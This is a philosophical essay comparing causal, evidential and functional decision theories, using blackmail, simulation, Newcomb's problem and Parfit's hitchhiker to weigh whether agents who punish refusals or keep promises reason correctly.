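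The usual reply is that these possibilities aren't equally likely. A LessWrong contributor who takes the threat seriously argues that a future AI would probably want to exist, so it is more likely to punish people for hindering it than for helping it. This is a good reply to the claim that the possible demands cancel out exactly. But at her usual stakes, Alice should pay only if refusing raises her chance of punishment by more than 10 percentage points.

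The reply looks stronger when the threatened harm is enormous, because even a minute difference would then be enough. But Alice would have to know which way the difference goes. She can't infer this from an AI's desire to exist, because rival AIs could share that desire, and helping to create one may make the others less likely to exist. The contributor suggests that the AIs might act as a group towards humans, but this needs an argument that they would agree on what to demand.

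*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* tries to break the symmetry another way, by considering whether Alice might already be in a simulation. Suppose that one person in 10,000 ever thinks about this kind of blackmail in the ordinary world, but almost everyone does in a universe that blackmailers have filled with simulated targets. If Alice finds herself thinking about it, she should multiply her odds of being in the second kind of universe by about 10,000. Odds of one in a billion would become about one in 100,000.

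But the post concedes that any hypothesis on which most observers share her exact thoughts gets the same boost in probability. One such hypothesis is a universe full of simulated people whom someone rewards for refusing. The post's author later doubted the calculation for a different reason: each hypothesis contains exactly one observer who is *her*.

Opposed demands from other possible blackmailers also weaken Bob's motive. If Alice can't tell him apart from them, her choice can't depend on what he in particular would do, so he has no reason to punish her, even under TDT.

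### When Bob might be the simulation

Now suppose that Alice's model of Bob is as good as it could be. She runs a complete simulation of him and shows it a refusal. She pays the real Bob if the simulated one punishes her, and refuses if he doesn't. She has to make sure that the simulated Bob can't tell he is a simulation, since otherwise he could punish her in the simulation and spare her in reality.

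A Bob who sees that Alice has refused should therefore consider that he may be the simulation, and that the real Alice hasn't decided yet. Let *s* now be his credence (his degree of belief) that he is. If he is the simulation, punishing her causes her to pay the real Bob 100. If he isn't, it costs him 10. Assume that sparing her gains nothing either way. Under CDT, he should punish her if

100*s* > 10(1 − *s*),

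that is, if *s* is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. If he thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, punishing her is worth 45.

Bob is unsure only of his place in the order of events. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post, makes this argument for Newcomb's problem. A commenter on the post compares this uncertainty to that of someone who doesn't know whether she is a famous person's grandchild or great-grandchild. Few people would consider that kind of ignorance a problem for CDT.

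The calculation assumes that Alice acts on what the simulation does. If *s* is 50% and she pays less than 10% of the time after seeing the simulated Bob punish her, Bob should spare her. The calculation also assumes that the simulated Bob cares about the real Bob's money. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes the same assumption in Newcomb's problem and says the argument may fail there, but that anyone designing such an agent would probably want it to care.

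In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent who gives equal credence to being real and being simulated expects to get $499,500 more by taking one box than by taking both. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, trace the idea that the agent might be simulated to Scott Aaronson in 2005 and Radford Neal in 2006, among others.

They then consider a Predictor who is right only 75% of the time. It tosses a coin, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills box B if the simulation takes only that box. On heads, it fills the box at random. Philosophers disagree about how confident the agent should be that she is the simulation. "Halfers" reason that she was going to face the problem either way, so they give heads and tails equal credence and put the chance that she is simulated at 1/4. "Thirders" count the copies of her that would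 exist in each case, one after heads and two after tails, and put the chance at 1/3.

Bob's case is more complicated, because the number of Bobs who see a refusal depends on how Bob responds to one. Suppose Alice simulates him with probability *c* and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to pay. If Bob would spare her, each simulated refusal leads to a real one, so two Bobs see a refusal. If he would punish her, she pays because of the simulation's result, and only the simulated Bob sees a refusal. The table shows the result if he reasons as a thirder, weighting each Bob by how likely he is to exist and see a refusal.

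| | Bob expects to punish | Bob expects to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the simulated Bob | *c* | *c* |
| Weight of a real Bob facing a refusal | (1 − *c*)/2 | (1 − *c*)/2 + *c* |
| Benefit of punishing, if simulated | 110 | 100 |
| Cost of punishing, if real | 10 | 10 |
| Punishing is better if | *c* > 1/23 | *c* > 1/19 |

The benefit in the first column is 110 because, if the simulated Bob spared Alice, she would refuse and the real Bob would spend 10 punishing her. If Bob could choose a policy in advance, he would do best to punish refusals when *c* is above 1/21. When *c* is 1/21, Alice predicts him correctly 11/21 of the time, which is the threshold a TDT Bob uses. A CDT Bob who thinks he may be a simulation can therefore behave almost like a TDT Bob who chooses a policy before hearing from Alice. They can differ only when *c* is between 1/23 and 1/19 (about 4.3% and 5.3%), where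 the CDT Bob does whatever he expected to do.

### How close this brings CDT to TDT

Bob's numbers illustrate a general result. Piccione and Rubinstein showed that if other parts of the world depend on an agent only through exact copies of her, and she reasons as a thirder, then CDT always allows the policy she would have chosen in advance. CDT may also allow other policies, as it does for Bob when *c* is 5%.

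Cooper and colleagues ask whether this still works when the connection is looser. In one example, Dorothea is in a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who chooses twice and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. She can model this by imagining that Theodora runs three simulations of her before each choice, follows the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise does the opposite. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so her credence that she is real is 1/7.

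The method extends to any case in which the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities. If that behaviour jumps suddenly, then in some cases no reasonable set of beliefs about being a simulation makes CDT allow the best policy. For example, a target's behaviour jumps if she pays whenever Bob is at least 50% likely to punish her and never pays otherwise.

When the method works, CDT's choices can be closer to UDT's than to TDT's. On the usual reading, a TDT agent in counterfactual mugging keeps her $100 after seeing the coin land heads. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that a CDT agent might pay in a similar case. If she is 50% confident that the predictor is simulating her, paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as for an updateless agent before the toss. Likewise, a TDT Bob who takes Alice's refusal as given spares her, but a CDT Bob who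 thinks he may be Alice's simulation of him does not.

The theories still rely on different reasoning. Cooper and colleagues point out that an agent who may be a simulation can causally affect either her physical choice or the prediction, depending on which copy she is, but never both. Under TDT, her decision determines both at once. A TDT Bob can therefore take Alice's prediction into account when he chooses a policy, even if he is certain that he is the real Bob.

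In his thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett tries to get this result from causation alone, without any doubt about who the agent is. He argues that a theory should take predictors into account if and only if it takes simulations into account, since a predictor could always work by simulating the agent, and a copy's choice can serve as a prediction. On his theory, the relevant influence comes from having been the kind of agent who acts in a certain way, which causes both the prediction and the act. Bob's code could play this role, because Alice read it before she decided. Bob would then punish her for causal reasons, but only by evaluating a disposition he had before she refused, which orthodox causal theorists think he should take as given.

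### Carlsmith's objections

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doesn't think that doubts about being a simulation can save CDT. His first objection is that the argument fails for agents who care only about themselves. A simulated Bob whom Alice will switch off as soon as he answers may not care about another Bob's money. Punishing her would then gain him nothing if he is simulated and cost him 10 if he is real, so he should spare her unless he is certain that he is simulated. Carlsmith argues that saying Bob *ought* to care about the real Bob criticises Bob's preferences but doesn't defend CDT.

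He also doubts that an accurate predictor has to run a simulation. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that a reliable one almost certainly does, because an agent could use any mental process the predictor failed to model to make an unpredictable choice. This is plausible if the agent is trying to be unpredictable. But if Bob wants Alice to foresee punishment, he has no reason to hide his decision from her, and she might deduce it with a short proof. There would then be no simulation of Bob, so he could not be one. Cooper and colleagues suggest that he could identify with her prediction anyway, because it matches his behaviour exactly. That would bring CDT closer to TDT, but it requires Bob to believe that he might be a line in a proof, which is much harder to accept than that he might be a simulation.

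Carlsmith adds that such doubts aren't what persuades him to take one box. He imagines playing Newcomb's problem many times with toy money and finding the opaque box full whenever he takes it alone. By the time he played for real money, he would feel he was choosing between a million dollars and a thousand, without asking whether he was simulated. He admits this intuition is strongest when the predictor has a very detailed model of him.

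Carlsmith's most serious objection comes from the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one twin wears a blue hat and the other a red one, and each knows which twin she is. If the hats don't affect how they reason, their choices still match, and Carlsmith thinks they should still cooperate. But a CDT agent would betray her twin, because she can no longer cite uncertainty about which twin she is as a reason to cooperate.

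We can change Alice's simulation in the same way, so that the simulated Bob sees a blue lamp and the real Bob sees a red one. Bob knows what the colours mean. An updateless Bob can adopt a policy of punishing refusals whichever lamp he sees, and if Alice knows that he ignores the colour, her simulation still predicts him well. A CDT Bob who cares about the real Bob's money punishes her if he sees the blue lamp, because this causes her to pay, but not if he sees the red one. Alice then can't use her simulation to tell whether he is bluffing, even though it is perfect in every detail except the lamp.

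## Whether causal decision theory's refusal counts in its favour

A CDT Bob who knows that he is the real Bob leaves Alice alone after she refuses, whatever she predicted. That is good for Alice and can seem to favour CDT, but the same reasoning stops Bob from keeping a promise once he has her money, so she won't pay him for one. Critics of CDT think such losses show that the theory is wrong, while its defenders think they show only that some situations reward irrational people.

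### The price of being unable to promise

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the loss can be very large. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver wants $1,000 on arrival, being left in the desert is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000, and the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy.

A CDT traveller who promised to pay would be lying, so 99 times out of 100 the driver leaves him in the desert, and his expected loss is $990,000. If the driver also disbelieves an honest traveller 1% of the time, a traveller who will pay loses an average of $10,990, which is 99% of $1,000 plus 1% of $1,000,000. He would still lose less on average than the CDT traveller if the driver judged people correctly only 50.1% of the time.

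An FDT traveller pays, but an EDT traveller does no better than a CDT traveller, because he already knows he is safe when he decides whether to pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a different story. In both, someone provides $1,000,000 of value only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing that he has it, will give up $1,000. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the driver's story has moral overtones, since a traveller who keeps the money betrays someone who saved his life. A causal theorist can welcome this explanation, because CDT tells the traveller to pay if keeping the money would cause him more than $1,000 worth of guilt. If he would feel no guilt, our sense that he should pay may be a judgement about his character.

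### The argument from utility

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the grounds that agents who follow it get more of what they want. They say everyone should therefore be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that if some other theory were correct, parents would have reason to hide decision theory textbooks from their children.

This argument needs a restriction, because someone can always devise a problem that rewards a bad theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which tells people to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It does very well if a predictor rewards only its followers. They therefore compare theories only in problems they call fair, meaning that the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. This excludes a problem in which a predictor scans your brain and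 fines you for following CDT. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because its Predictor cares only about which boxes you will take. They say they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and fines anyone who does the same thing as the copy. The fine depends only on behaviour, but an FDT agent will always pay it and a CDT agent might not. This seems unfair, and the natural remedy is to compare the CDT agent with a copy of itself instead. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to make such adjustments in a principled way.

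Alice's treatment of Bob seems fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's informal standard. She responds to what she predicts he would do if she refused, regardless of how he would reach that decision. If she predicts him correctly 90% of the time and pays when she expects punishment, an FDT Bob averages 89 and a CDT Bob averages 10. So if the traveller's rescue is evidence for FDT, Bob's profits from extortion are evidence for it too. Yudkowsky and Soares list resistance to extortion among FDT's benefits, but by their argument, success at extorting other people counts equally in FDT's favour.

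### Schwarz and the one-dollar blackmailer

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepts that people can benefit from being disposed to act irrationally. In his example, Stormy has discovered an indiscretion of Donald's and is considering blackmail. If he refuses to pay and exposes her as a blackmailer, both suffer, and he ends up worse off than if he had paid. A rational Donald would therefore pay, and Stormy can foresee this. If she knew he was irrational enough to expose her, she would leave him alone. Schwarz denies that this makes exposing her rational, much as Parfit denied that Schelling's drugged man acts rationally.

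Schwarz then makes the stakes lopsided. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but you are already being blackmailed, and nothing you do now will change that.

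Schwarz's example needs an extraordinarily accurate blackmailer. Suppose she demands $1, ruin would cost you $1,000,000, and she always recognises people who would pay. FDT then recommends refusing only if she wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. If she makes this mistake once in a thousand times, a policy of refusing costs $1,000 on average, so an FDT agent pays the dollar. When a reader put a similar point to Schwarz in 2022, he replied that some blackmailers could be reliable enough without being perfect. He is right, and a recommendation can be wrong even if it applies only in rare cases. But most people's intuitions about a one-dollar demand probably come from imagining a less accurate blackmailer.

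Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better, because the answer depends on whom we compare. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000, threatens $1,000,000 of damage, always recognises payers and mistakes 0.05% of refusers for payers. She approaches 10,000 people of each kind.

| | People who would pay | People who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Number she threatens | 10,000 | 5 |
| Average loss among everyone | $1,000 | $500 |
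| Average loss among those she threatens | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

People who refuse blackmail do better as a group, but among people who have to decide, they do a thousand times worse. Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decisions, however they came about. He admits he can't prove this is the right test. Yudkowsky and Soares can't prove theirs is either, because counting the people the blackmailer left alone already assumes that a choice gets credit for what she predicted.

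The same objection applies to the notion of a fair problem. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the player's winnings depend partly on the contents of the opaque box, which he can't control. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the contents depend on his decision, but this is what the two sides disagree about. Schwarz concludes that nobody has an independent standard of fairness by which FDT always wins.

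He adds a case in which he thinks FDT agents have worse lives. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having children, while a CDT agent has none and is happy. *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, an online reply, objects that the two agents face different prospects, since only the FDT agent's existence is at risk. If the father had followed CDT instead, the comparison would favour the FDT agent. The reply argues that any fair comparison should give each theory the same payoffs and probabilities.

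This is a reasonable answer to the case about the father, but causal theorists make a very similar complaint about Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers are usually offered far more money.

### What average returns can show

Evidential theorists used the argument from utility against CDT long before FDT existed. Philosophers call it "Why ain'cha rich?", after a paper by David Lewis. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) turns the argument against evidential theorists with a game in which a causal theory earns three times as much as EDT.

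A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "up" or "down". A demon, who hasn't seen the coin, hears the announcement and guesses how it landed. The demon wants to guess correctly and has already predicted the player's whole strategy almost perfectly. The player's payoffs are as follows:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses correctly | Demon guesses wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
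| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, "down" | 44 | 0 |

After heads, everyone says "up". After tails, an EDT player reasons that if he says "down", the demon has probably predicted this and will know that the coin landed tails, which is worth 44. If he says "up", the demon has probably predicted that he always says "up" and will have to guess at random, which is worth 34 on average. So he says "down", and he averages 42 across heads and tails.

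Causal theorists disagree about problems like the one after tails, where the better announcement depends on the demon's prediction. On Gallow's version of CDT, the player adds up what each announcement would earn under the two possible predictions. "Up" would earn 34 or 40, for a total of 74, and "down" would earn 22 or 44, for a total of 66, so he says "up". Because he always says "up", the demon learns nothing from his announcement, and he averages 127.

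Weatherson doesn't conclude that Gallow's theory is better. If the prize were less than 60 instead of 400, the EDT player would earn more on average. Yet the prize is available only after heads, when both players do the same thing, and neither considers it in the one situation where they disagree. Average returns therefore show which theory it would have been best to adopt before the game, but not which choice is right after tails, if a choice should depend only on its prospects from then on.

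FDT agents reject that last condition, and Weatherson says his argument does not affect theories like theirs. In his game, an agent who chose the best strategy in advance would match the more successful player each time, always saying "up" when the prize is 400 and using the EDT player's strategy when it is below 60. So the example stops evidential theorists, but not functional ones, from relying on average returns. Against FDT, Weatherson mentions cases in which someone knows a generally reliable predictor has made a mistake. Schwarz's one-dollar demand is such a case for anyone who is sure to refuse.

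In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends CDT by considering how a predictor might actually work. Neal argues that an experimenter could run Newcomb's problem today by sorting people into categories and predicting that each person will do what most people in their category do. One-boxers would be richer on average, because more of them belong to categories that the experimenter expects to take one box. But nobody changes category by leaving $1,000 behind, so Neal thinks people should take both boxes.

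He makes the same point about a prisoner's dilemma in which betraying your partner earns you $1,000 and costs them $1,000,000. Suppose there are two equally large groups, one in which 90% of people cooperate and one in which 10% do, and everyone is paired with someone from their own group. Cooperators then average $820,000 and betrayers $181,000. But anyone in either group would still gain $1,000 by betraying, whatever their partner did.

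Neal thinks this puts functional theorists in difficulty. If FDT recommends taking both boxes when the predictor uses categories, its followers will be poorer than one-boxers, just like followers of CDT. If it recommends taking one box, functional theorists have to suppose that if someone chose differently now, the people whose behaviour the predictor studied would have chosen differently too, which Neal finds extravagant. Their best answer is probably to take both boxes and say that, under FDT, a choice gets credit only for what depends on it. But then FDT agents don't always end up richer, and the argument from utility needs a theory of dependence.

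Neal's argument matters less if Alice has Bob's source code, because she is then modelling his decision and not just the category he belongs to. Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction requires a conscious simulation. CDT would then also recommend taking one box, because the agent might be the simulation.

Realistic cases don't all favour CDT, though. In a discussion with a reader of his blog, Schwarz considered three pilots who control a plane by majority vote and have the same data. If any two of them disagree, something has gone wrong and the plane should land early. Each pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, and then landing early is best. CDT therefore seems to recommend that all three vote to land early, even on a normal day. Schwarz found this perplexing and noted that such a case would be relatively easy to set up.

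### A seller who profits from causal reasoning

The traveller and the player in Newcomb's problem miss out on something good. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an agent who could keep all his money but chooses to lose some of it.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth $0.75 on average and he should expect to lose $0.25, which is why a buyer who follows evidential or functional decision theory buys neither.

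A CDT buyer treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy the first box and the second box, and *p*₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of the boxes has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. He values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. Once he has bought it, he believes, as the seller does, that it is probably empty.

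The seller doesn't need to be nearly this accurate. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still expects a profit of at least $0.05, and she makes about $0.055 on each sale.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then make the loss certain. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so under CDT he pays. He could have kept all his money by rejecting both offers, so he can't easily complain that the problem was rigged.

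Schwarz gives the best causal reply in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He thinks an act is rational only if it still looks best at the moment of choice. A buyer who is about to take the first box should believe that the money is in the second, so taking the first isn't rational, and neither is taking the second. The buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, she can't do better than chance, and he makes an average profit of $0.50. He then has no reason to pay on Monday, and he does better than an EDT buyer.

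This reply is much weaker if the seller can predict how the buyer will break the tie. Schwarz says that no choice is then stable. He adds that buying nothing would seem intuitively better, or else that the rules of rationality may give no answer. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect such predictability to be common, because a deterministic program can't surprise someone who has its source code. Even if the buyer can toss a coin, the seller could watch him and empty the boxes if he does. He would then pay a dollar for an empty box, so he would go back to choosing a box himself.

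They also consider a more cautious version of CDT, in which a buyer who can't settle on exact probabilities judges each box by the least favourable estimate he takes seriously. He would then buy nothing, and would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This avoids the loss without abandoning the causal approach, but gives up the standard practice of maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities.

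Schwarz seems more troubled by a second example, from Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle*. You take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one, with A following C. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects you to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a debt of $100 in the one before. If you took A and expect to keep it, B probably holds $100. If you took A and expect to exchange it, A probably holds the debt and B nothing. Either way, the exchange seems to be worth $100 and costs $60. A CDT agent therefore makes the exchange, and usually ends up with an empty box and $60 less than it started with. An EDT agent keeps the first box and breaks even.

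Gallow urges caution about drawing conclusions from a series of choices. According to Schwarz, Gallow thinks a person at different times is like several people who can each act rationally and together bring about a bad result. Schwarz doubts this, since the person wants the same total payoff at each stage. He compares the case to Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor gives causal agents worse boxes. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (*Theory and Decision*, 2024) argues that under the assumptions behind such charges of inconsistency, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates has similar trouble. If so, the buyer's loss in the single sale would be the stronger evidence against CDT, because it involves only one decision.

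### Who benefits when Bob won't punish

A CDT Bob's refusal to punish mainly benefits Alice. CDT ranks acts by how well they serve the agent's own goals, and Alice's safety isn't one of Bob's goals unless he cares about her. His harmlessness isn't a success by CDT's own standard, since Bob would pay to become a punisher if he could do so before Alice read his code. Yudkowsky and Soares's test gives a similar result, because Bob's parents should be glad to hear that he follows FDT and Alice's parents should be alarmed.

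Sparing targets can benefit Bob if he would otherwise overestimate how many of them give in. An FDT Bob who believes that 30% of targets are responsive will punish refusals. If the true figure is 5%, he loses an average of 4.5 units per target, while a CDT Bob loses nothing.

The balance also changes if we consider a population whose members are sometimes blackmailers and sometimes targets. Suppose that they predict each other perfectly and that we can add up their utilities. When a threat works, Alice's loss of 100 cancels Bob's gain. When both refuse to give way, they lose 1,010 between them. CDT agents avoid both outcomes, but they miss out on the exchange in which Alice pays for a reward, which would leave the pair 140 better off. A population of FDT agents would need more than seven of these exchanges to make up for each stand-off. Nobody knows how often either would happen. Knowing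 would help us decide which agents we should want to live among, but it wouldn't tell us whether Bob reasons correctly.

A CDT agent may herself need protection when she is the target, since she pays in mechanical blackmail. Schwarz would solve this by changing what she wants. If Donald were proud enough to prefer ruining Stormy to paying her, CDT would tell him to refuse, and she would leave him alone. Schwarz suggests that a CDT agent with "a vengeful streak" would rarely face blackmail. But Alice would refuse a Bob who is certain to punish her only if her pride were worth more than 900 units to her, while Bob needs only a little over 10 units of satisfaction from revenge to carry out his threats. Giving everyone enough pride to resist blackmail could therefore make many of them willing to blackmail others.

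Blackmail is a useful test in this dispute because it separates success from decency. The traveller who pays his driver is honest, and he is also better off for being the kind of person who pays, so it is hard to tell which of these makes paying seem right. If Bob is the kind of person who punishes refusals, he is better off for it, but he is cruel. Anyone who thinks the traveller should pay because people who pay do well has the same reason to think Bob should punish Alice. To approve of paying but not of punishing, they have to appeal to morality or, like Gauthier, distinguish a promise that has worked from a threat that has failed.
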